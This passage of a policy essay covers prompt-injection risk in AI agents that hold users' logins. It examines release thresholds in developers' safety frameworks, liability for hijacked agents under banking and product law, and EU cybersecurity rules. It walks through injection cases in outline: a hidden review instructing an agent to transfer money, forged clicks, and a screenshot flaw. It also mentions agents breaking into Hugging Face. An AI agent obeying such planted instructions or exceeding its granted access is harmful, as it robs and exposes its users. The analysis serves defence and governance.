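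Attack success rates fell so far between early 2025 and mid-2026 that a company launching at the end of that period, such as Apple, could offer much better protection. But Apple also benefited from what others had learned, and its engineers cited Willison's three conditions in their advice to app developers. If every company had waited as long as Apple, some of those lessons would have come later too, though automated attackers and hired testers produced many of them without putting any customer at risk.

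A short delay to fix a known flaw is much easier to justify than waiting for a complete solution, which might never come. Perplexity opened Comet to everyone a day after Brave found the screenshot flaw. If Perplexity had fixed the flaw before the wider release, it would have lost some growth. Few people would have switched to a riskier browser in the meantime, and those waiting for Comet would have received it without that flaw.

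## Do developers' own release rules cover this risk?

A developer could write down what would make it hold back a launch before a rival's product puts it under pressure. The large laboratories already have such documents, called safety frameworks. In them, a company lists dangerous capabilities a model might develop, and commits to test new models for them and not to release a model that crosses a set threshold until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. The frameworks cover catastrophic risks, and neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's sets a limit on how easily a stranger can hijack an agent that is logged in to someone's email.

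### How Operator passed

Before launching Operator in January 2025, OpenAI graded it in four categories: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; persuasion; and autonomy, which includes the ability to copy itself or acquire resources. The grades were low, medium, high and critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place. Operator scored medium for persuasion and low for the rest.

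OpenAI reused GPT-4o's persuasion and cybersecurity grades for Operator, which is built on that model, and ran new tests only for weapons and autonomy. In one weapons test, Operator had to log in to a DNA supplier's website with an email address and password supplied by the testers, and it reached the upload page in all ten attempts. OpenAI counted this as evidence about biological threats, and no grade depended on what a hostile page could make Operator do once it had logged in.

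OpenAI separately tested how easily the model could be hijacked, but all four grades could have been the same even if the finished model had been as easy to hijack as the unprotected one. OpenAI might still have held Operator back, and it reportedly did delay the launch over prompt injection. But its managers would have made that decision without any published threshold requiring it.

The cybersecurity grade measures how well a model can attack other people's computers, not how easily the model itself can be hijacked. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards, but its framework had no threshold for how often prompt injections worked against Astra.

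### The current frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, rewritten in April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If each victim of a hijacked agent lost $1,000, an attacker would have to rob at least 200 million people to cause that much economic damage.

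OpenAI says it set a high threshold for its Preparedness Framework so that the worst risks get the attention they deserve, and that its other safety work deals with smaller harms. This division is reasonable because a committee that reviews every possible harm may neglect the worst ones. But it leaves the smaller harms without a public rule on when to stop a launch. Less than three months after launching Operator, OpenAI also moved persuasion, Operator's highest-scoring category, out of the framework. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI handles persuasion through usage restrictions and investigations of misuse instead.

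OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, with a much lower threshold. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A web page that hijacked a million agents and cost each user $1,000 would reach that amount. One of the framework's categories, loss of control, includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a person did it, so a mass hijacking might arguably count. But OpenAI grades models in this category by how well they handle complex work, deceive people and evade monitoring, so a model could get the lowest grade on all three and still follow the instructions on every hostile page it read.

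The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets an even higher bar, defining catastrophic risk as harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. In 2024, the company relied on an earlier version of the policy to argue that computer use needed no new safeguards.

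The frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft published in 2025 all covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's also covered models that could automate AI research. None made resistance to prompt injection a condition of release.

### When a rival is less careful

Some frameworks also set out what the company will do if a competitor takes fewer precautions. These clauses concern catastrophic risk, so they apply only by analogy to agents that hold a user's credentials.

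Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share evidence that they are.

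In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for dropping risk areas from the framework. He acknowledged that other laboratories did some of the same things, but added, "Reality does not grade on a curve." He was not writing about the rival clause there, but his remark is also a good objection to it, because a company can be more careful than its worst competitor and still not be careful enough.

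Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security standards alone. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

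Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause.

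Critics disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment", and thought it would be odd to read this as depending on what rivals did. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency". Anthropic later widened it to cover any case in which a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection.

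Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously, and they doubt that a published risk assessment will get the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They note that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could have forced a pause.

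A few months later, OpenAI showed that a company can slow down on its own, at least briefly. After its agents broke into Hugging Face and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the critical level, it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI was partly making up for missing rules, as a critic had observed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet said how it would respond to critical capabilities. Astra came out on 3 September, so the episode is weak evidence that a company would accept a long delay.

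The case for these rival clauses is much weaker for agents with a user's logins. If one company's model will help a terrorist build a weapon, another company's refusal may not prevent the attack. But an agent's safeguards protect its users whatever other companies sell. When Perplexity launched Comet without confirmation prompts, the prompts in OpenAI's Operator remained just as useful to Operator's users. A careful developer can still lose customers to a careless one, and those customers may end up less safe. That could justify releasing a well-protected agent sooner, but not removing its protections.

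### What companies could do together

The Frontier Model Forum's June 2026 brief on agent security is the nearest thing to a joint position among developers, but it sets no maximum attack success rate and no condition for release. It describes methods the Forum's members use, such as directories of vetted tools and checks that stop an agent from opening web addresses built to carry stolen data, and divides responsibility among developers, the companies that deploy agents, suppliers of tools, the websites agents visit, and users. It acknowledges that many agent security problems have no standard benchmark, and calls for tests of reliability on sensitive tasks even when nobody is attacking.

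Agreeing on a benchmark would be an easy first step. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on Gray Swan's, but with different sets of attacks. They could both use the same set for six months at a time and publish the results on launch day. New attacks would still have to replace old ones, or developers would learn to pass the test without making their agents safer.

An agreement to launch later would be legally riskier. The Sherman Act in the United States and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity had agreed to hold back their browser agents for six months in 2025, customers would have had less choice, and a court might not have accepted safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding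 by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court ruled that a defence can't rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

Such strictness is justified because companies that agree on a common level of protection may choose a low one. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers face less legal risk if they write an open technical standard and each decide separately when to launch. They can also lobby together for a law that makes everyone wait. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours having laboratories act collectively to pace development while governments change their incentives and help them coordinate, and it promises concrete proposals later.

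### What a release rule for agents would contain

A useful rule would cover the product as well as the model, since the same model can do far more damage with access to an inbox than without it. It would also set a maximum attack success rate for each surface, such as coding or browsing, because a model that resists attacks while coding may fail in a browser. OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates, but their frameworks set no maximum.

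The right maximum depends on how many people have the agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that each user's agent encounters one attack a year and the developer is willing to accept 100 hijackings a year. If the agent resists every attack in *n* representative scenarios, the developer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. It could then admit up to

100 ÷ (3/*n*) ≈ 33*n* users.

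A perfect result on the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser test would justify releasing an agent to about 4,300 users. Releasing it to a million users would require a perfect result on about 30,000 scenarios. A developer could justify a wider release by limiting what a hijacked agent can reach, since each failure would then do less harm.

This calculation also gives a condition for widening access. Operator's release plan had no such condition, and OpenAI wrote only that it would expand slowly "as we learn and improve". Anthropic came closer in November 2025, when it published improved test results as it opened its Chrome extension to more subscribers. But it had not announced beforehand what result it would require, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a worse one would have stopped the expansion.

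Outsiders should run the prompt injection tests, and they should be free to adapt their attacks to the product customers will get. OpenAI gave outside testers access to Operator before launch, but Anthropic was still setting up Opus 5's bug bounty when it released the model. Anthropic's catastrophic-risk policy has a good rule for choosing reviewers. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. Anthropic could apply the same rule to its prompt injection testers.

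Someone also needs the authority to block a release. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide whether the company's assessment of catastrophic risk is adequate. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Neither framework gives the head of information security a veto over a browser agent. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection unsolved the day after Atlas launched. A rule could have required his signature before the launch, and a published explanation if the chief executive overruled him.

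OpenAI now has a rule for when to pause work inside its own laboratory. If monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. Customers have no comparable public guarantee of when a developer will withdraw access. Claude for Chrome, for example, stayed available while a forged-click flaw was unfixed. A developer could promise to switch off logged-in browsing if an outsider demonstrates a working attack and no fix is ready within, say, two weeks. Users could still browse logged out in the meantime, so the developer wouldn't have to withdraw the whole product.

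## Who pays when an agent misuses a login?

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to find a vacuum cleaner. The agent works in the user's browser, which is logged in to a shop and a bank. Hidden instructions in a product review tell the agent to open the bank's site and send $2,000 to a stranger, and it does. The thief owes the money back but can't be found. The user therefore loses $2,000 unless the bank, the agent's developer or the shop has to cover it.

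### The bank

The bank is the first place for the user to seek a refund, because American law makes banks refund many thefts even when the bank did nothing wrong. The rules are in Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. Under the regulation's definition, quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it.

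A consumer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. One who reports later can lose up to $500, and one who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything the thief takes after that. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits. If the case goes to court, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorised the transfer.

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes any transfer started by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", which matters a great deal for agents. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* defines an access device as a card, code or other means of getting into the account. The official commentary, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, gives the example of a family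 member or co-worker. Someone who lends a nephew a debit card for groceries has to pay if he buys a bicycle with it, unless they had already told the bank that he could no longer use the card.

*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, treats an AI agent like the nephew and calls the question "largely settled". In its view, anyone who shares a login with a person or an AI bears the consequences unless they had told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. The user in the example would therefore lose the $2,000.

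The comparison with the nephew has weaknesses. Regulation E's exception applies to a "person", which means a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could answer that the person is the developer, which is a company, but then the exception applies only if the user gave the developer the access device. Whether that happened depends on the product. A user who logs in to a bank in their own browser hasn't given anyone the password, even if an agent then uses the session. But if the browser runs on the developer's computers, the user has arguably given the developer a way into the account, even if the model never sees the password.

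The nephew also chose to buy the bicycle, whereas the agent in the example carried out the orders of a thief the user had never dealt with. In a similar case, the *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for Regulation E, treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing a login and then uses it. It would be odd to refund a person who reads out a password to a fake bank employee but not one whose software was misled by a fake product review. The bank's best reply is that the thief in the example never obtained the login, and the CFPB wrote its answer about fraudsters who did.

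The user seems to have the better argument when the agent runs in their own browser, but a weaker one when they have typed a password into the developer's system. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, concluded after a symposium with technology companies, merchants and consumer advocates that the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), another law firm's briefing, warns banks that they may unwittingly end up covering losses from agents' mistakes.

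Users would find it harder to recover money lost through an agent's mistake if no attacker was involved. If the agent bought the wrong vacuum cleaner for $2,000, the user had authorised it to shop and received something in return. The bank could then cite the example of the nephew with much more justification.

### European payment rules

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is unauthorised if the customer didn't consent to it in the way they had agreed with the bank. The bank must refund it by the end of the next business day, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports its suspicion to the authorities. If a thief used a stolen or misappropriated card or login, the customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss. A record that somebody used the right login doesn't by itself prove that the customer consented.

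A European consumer, unlike an American one, can lose the whole sum through gross negligence. The directive describes this as a significant degree of carelessness, such as keeping a PIN next to the card where others can easily find it. Installing a popular agent doesn't seem that careless, but a user who gave the agent access to a bank account against the developer's advice would have a weaker case. Developers' warnings about prompt injection could therefore help banks refuse refunds, as well as protecting the developers.

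European banks must also usually check an online payment in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone, and the second check must show the amount and the recipient. In the example, the user's phone would display a request to send money to a stranger. The user could refuse and lose nothing, but tapping "approve" out of habit might count as consent. If the bank skipped a legally required second check, the customer owes nothing unless they acted fraudulently.

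The directive gives a bank one way to recover its losses from the developer. Companies that provide the service of starting payments from customers' bank accounts must compensate the bank for unauthorised payments they are responsible for. An agent that makes bank transfers at a user's request arguably provides this service. Developers have good reason to dispute this, since they would also need a licence.

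### The developer

A user who gets nothing from the bank could try to recover the money from the developer, but the product's terms may limit the amount. In 2025, OpenAI's American consumer terms offered its services "as is" and limited the company's total liability to the larger of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Anthropic's consumer terms that year had the same $100 minimum but counted only six months of payments. A subscriber paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. For someone paying $200 a month, the limits were $2,400 and $1,200, so only OpenAI's was high enough to cover the whole theft.

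The terms also made users responsible for activity on their accounts, and Anthropic's guidance on agents extended this to purchases Claude makes for them. OpenAI's terms sent most disputes to private arbitration and barred class actions, so victims would find it hard to share the cost of a lawyer. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details "while disclaiming any responsibility for data security". Amazon was about to sue Perplexity, so it had good reason to describe the terms unfavorably.

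Courts don't enforce every clause of this kind. California, for instance, doesn't let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or deliberate injury. An ordinary negligence claim is harder to win, even without a cap, because American courts often refuse to award damages for a financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. They are especially reluctant when the two sides had a contract that could have dealt with the loss.

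Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law doesn't create a new right to compensation or remove other defences. The developer in the example could still argue that the thief caused the loss, that the user ignored a warning, or that the terms cap the damages. Because AB 316 also covers people who use AI, if the $2,000 had belonged to the user's employer, the user couldn't answer the employer's claim by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

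The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes much further for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI systems that run on the developer's computers. A person harmed by a product has to prove that it was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Contract terms can't exclude or cap this liability.

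Several of the directive's provisions fit hijacked agents well. Courts must take cybersecurity into account when they decide whether a product is defective, and the manufacturer's liability doesn't shrink because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage. The manufacturer also remains responsible for a defect it could have fixed with a security update. The directive has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but a developer that has published warnings about prompt injection could hardly rely on it.

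Yet the directive wouldn't cover the loss of the $2,000. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. It excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy. If a hijacked agent deleted a user's family photographs, the developer might owe the cost of restoring them. If the agent emptied the user's bank account or sent their medical letters to a stranger, the user would have to claim under another law. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include OpenClaw, at least in the form Steinberger first released.

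### The website

The shop in the example published the hostile review, but it probably won't have to pay. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. A shop that doesn't want to deal with agents' mistakes may prefer to keep agents out, and Amazon has gone to court to do that.

Before Perplexity launched its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that Perplexity's agents were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Comet's assistant used it anyway, and the browser didn't send the label that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon found another way to recognise and block Comet, and Perplexity released an update to get around the block. Perplexity disputes that it did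 this knowingly.

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. According to Payments Dive, Amazon asked for damages and an injunction. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor". To win under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss in a year.

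Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, though she had called the decision close. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports her reasoning that Comet lacked Amazon's authorisation even if the user had given permission. She ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued, but the appeals court suspended the order.

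On 4 August the Ninth Circuit appeals court cancelled it in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The three judges decided that Perplexity probably hadn't entered Amazon's computers, without deciding whether a user's permission outweighs a website's objection. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity and receives instructions on what to do next, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool.

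They also worried that if Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, as Amazon argued, its users might be guilty of helping, because the Act is mainly a criminal law. Amazon's evidence that Comet was a security risk didn't persuade them either. Only one of the dangers Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

The decision may not protect agents that work differently. OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, runs on the company's own computers, which communicate directly with the shop. The judges also left open what would happen if Perplexity had more control over its assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the decision was the first by a federal appeals court on how these laws apply to AI agents. The judges declined to say whether Perplexity could be liable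 in tort, the branch of law that covers negligence, and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with customers.

On 10 September, the appeals court refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The weekend before, it had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

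Perplexity's victory could be unhelpful to the user who lost $2,000. A bank might borrow the judges' reasoning and argue that a user who accesses a website through an agent also starts the transfers the agent makes there. The transfer would then fail the first part of Regulation E's definition, because nobody "other than the consumer" had started it. But the judges limited their ruling to computer access, while the issue in payments law is who had authority to move the money. Their view that an agent is a tool and not a person also helps the user, since a tool can't be the "person" in Regulation E's exception.

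Amazon's move to contract law could also hurt users. The pop-up told Muse's users that Amazon's customers had agreed to its conditions, which forbid unauthorised agents. If a customer's agent breaks those conditions, Amazon could be less willing to refund an order the agent placed, or the customer could lose their account.

### How much reaches the developer

In an invented example, thieves take $2,000 from each victim, and banks refund half of the victims. One in ten of the others wins a claim against the developer, whose terms cap each payment at $240. The developer then pays an average of $12 per theft (0.5 × 0.1 × $240), or 0.6% of the loss. The table shows what the developer would pay without the cap, or if every unrefunded victim claimed successfully.

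| | One in ten unrefunded victims wins | All unrefunded victims win |
|---|---|---|
| $240 cap | $12 (0.6%) | $120 (6%) |
| No cap | $100 (5%) | $1,000 (50%) |

A developer would therefore bear a substantial share of this kind of loss only if the cap were removed and claims became easy to make. Removing the cap alone would do little, because few people will go to arbitration over $2,000, and if the cap stayed, easier claims would still pay at most $240 each. Even full liability might not delay a launch if waiting meant losing customers to a rival.

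Banks could change developers' incentives. A bank that refunds thousands of customers has a reason to pursue the developer and the lawyers to do it, and it never agreed to the developer's terms. It would still need a legal basis for its claim, and if it sued in its customers' place, it would probably face the same cap they do. A bank could more easily block agents from its site, as Amazon did.

Liability insurance does little for users while developers owe so little, because a policy pays only what the developer legally owes. A user with a $240 claim can't get a $2,000 refund from it. Some insurers are also wary of AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A user's own online fraud insurance might pay, unless it excludes transfers made by software the user had installed.

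Insurance would be more useful if a developer promised to refund victims and then insured the promise. If attackers robbed one user in 1,000 of $2,000 each year, the expected cost would be $2 per user a year, which a company charging $20 a month could afford. The insurer would want to see the agent's security tests and could charge less for a safer product, so the developer could save money by improving security even if customers never noticed. But one hostile web page can hijack many agents on the same day. If attackers used it to rob 100,000 users of $2,000 each, the refunds would come to $200 million, so an insurer would probably limit its total payout or require the developer to cap how much an agent can send without the user's approval.

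## What can regulators require?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, covers the security of software and connected devices. It could make every developer do security work before a launch, so that none gains an advantage by skipping it. The EU signed it on 23 October 2024, the day after Anthropic released computer use, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027, more than three years after the first of these agents came out.

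### Duties before sale

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software that a business supplies in the EU, free or paid, wherever the business is based. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks and meet a list of requirements, several of which apply well to agents. The product must have secure default settings, process only the data it needs, and protect the user's data and commands from manipulation the user hasn't authorised. These rules would have made it hard for Perplexity to justify letting a button for summarising a page also open an inbox.

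The Act also requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", meaning those an attacker could use in practice. Developers admit that prompt injection is such a vulnerability, so on a literal reading nobody could sell an agent. Regulators probably won't read it that way, because the requirements depend on the manufacturer's risk assessment and the overall standard is security appropriate to the risks. They could treat prompt injection in general as a risk to reduce, and a specific attack that others can reproduce, such as the forged-click attack on Anthropic's extension, as a flaw to fix before sale. David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests a stricter test for the general risk, which is that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

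Many agents run partly on the developer's computers. The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers this remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association, complained in *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) that the wording could also cover cloud services the Act was meant to exclude. The European Commission's guidance, issued on 27 July 2026, isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities to rely on it, according to its *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the guidance treats installed apps and browser extensions as products, but not web applications used only through a browser, unless they support a product's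 functions.

The Act therefore applies to Comet, Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT's desktop app. It probably also applies to OpenAI's cloud browser when that browser supports the installed app. An agent available only on a website would not be covered, even if it held the same logins.

Most manufacturers may check their own compliance. Browsers belong to a stricter class, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) includes "browsers with AI agent integration" in it. Browser makers can still assess themselves if they fully follow an approved EU standard, or if the browser is open-source and they publish its technical documentation. Otherwise they need an outside assessor. The standard for browsers, ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for browsers* (2026), was still a draft in August. If it isn't ready by December 2027, new AI browsers that aren't open-source will probably need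 an outside assessment.

A product falls into the stricter class only if browsing is its core function. The European Commission excludes, for example, a news app with a built-in browser. The same reasoning might exclude Claude in Chrome, because it is an add-on to a browser, and ChatGPT's desktop app, because it does so much else. The desktop app might then face a lighter check than Atlas, which it replaced, even though it has more access. Classifying agents by what they can access would make more sense.

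The European Union allows companies to release unfinished software that doesn't comply with its rules, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice. Operator might have qualified in its early months with such a notice. Atlas's agent would be harder to describe as a test, since OpenAI offered the preview to all Plus, Pro and Business subscribers.

Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from these duties until the manufacturer substantially modifies them. According to Addleshaw Goddard, an update may count as a substantial modification if it adds risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, such as by materially changing where data flows. Giving an agent access to logged-in accounts for the first time would probably qualify, but a routine model upgrade might not.

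Regulators can fine a firm that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the invented example of two firms deciding whether to wait, an extra cost above $52 million made both wait even when they paid for only 20% of users' losses. A 2.5% fine would reach that amount for a firm with a turnover of about $2.1 billion. If the firms expected regulators to catch only one early release in ten, the fine would have to be ten times as large, which would require a turnover of about $21 billion.

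### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting their weaknesses, which describes prompt injection fairly well. But whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. itcko's *EU AI Omnibus* lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the uses that count. Shopping and email aren't on that list, no matter how many accounts the agent can access. A developer that sells an agent for screening job applicants has to comply, and an employer that uses a general-purpose agent for the same task may take on the developer's duties.

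Those duties were due to start in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that an amending law appeared on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. It says one reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready first.

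The AI Act also regulates general-purpose models directly. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, the EU kept 2 August 2026 as the date when its AI Office could start enforcing those rules. Developers of the most powerful models must test them against attack, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their computers secure. The last duty mainly aims to prevent theft or tampering, and a developer could fully protect its model from both and still sell an agent that obeys a hostile web page.

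### Duties after sale

One part of the Cyber Resilience Act, its reporting duty, has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours, and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users. The duty covers products that were on sale before the Act, including today's agents.

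The Act's reporting requirement would not have applied to most of the attacks on agents described so far, even if it had been in force. It requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and Brave, Manifold and Zenity were only demonstrating attacks. Reports could eventually show whether criminal hijackings are as rare as they seem, but only if developers notice the hijackings. The reports go to government security teams, not to the public.

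A manufacturer must separately report severe incidents that threaten a product's ability to protect sensitive data. The theft of tokens from the servers behind an installed agent might count. The Drift theft probably wouldn't, because Drift ran as an online service.

Data-breach laws are better suited to such thefts. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company responsible for personal data has 72 hours after discovering a breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Every American state has a breach law too. California's law covers the theft of an email address together with its password, and since January 2026 it has generally given companies 30 days to notify residents.

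These laws work less well when an agent in a user's own browser sends the user's email to a thief. The developer may argue that it wasn't responsible for the data, and European data protection law doesn't apply to people handling messages for purely personal purposes. People who wrote to the user may never learn that their messages were stolen.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities "without delay", supply free security updates, and publish information about flaws they have fixed. They must do this for at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. If a product doesn't meet the requirements, the manufacturer must correct, withdraw or recall it. The Act sets no fixed deadline for repairs, but leaving the forged clicks unfixed for 54 days would be difficult to defend if, as Manifold thought, one line of code would have stopped them.

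### Enforcement after harm

The United States has no general law on how secure software must be before it is sold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, instead brings cases against companies for deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court confirmed that careless data security can meet this test.

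The FTC has already acted on a confused deputy flaw, in which one program can use another's permissions to do something it isn't allowed to do itself. In 2013 the phone maker HTC settled FTC charges that apps it had installed on its phones had this flaw. For example, an app without permission to use the microphone could record audio through HTC's voice recorder. HTC agreed to release patches and to have outsiders assess its security every two years for 20 years.

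A developer of agents would have defences that HTC lacked. It could argue that prompt injection has no complete fix, that it warned its users, and that they could have avoided the harm by browsing while logged out. The FTC could answer that users can't recognise a hostile page, and that people who wrote to those users had no choice. The FTC might also have trouble proving harm. In 2017 a judge dismissed an unfairness claim against D-Link, which makes routers and cameras, because the FTC hadn't identified anyone whose data had been stolen.

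A deception case would be easier to make against a company that advertised its agent as safe from hijacking. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly protected themselves from that charge by being candid about the risk.

FTC cases are a weak substitute for a rule. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offence, though it can if the company later breaks a settlement. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have "reasonable" security, because that requirement was too vague to enforce. The FTC's willingness to bring AI cases also changes with the government. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, citing the administration's policy on AI. Each case also binds only one company, so rivals can continue the same practices until the FTC acts against them.

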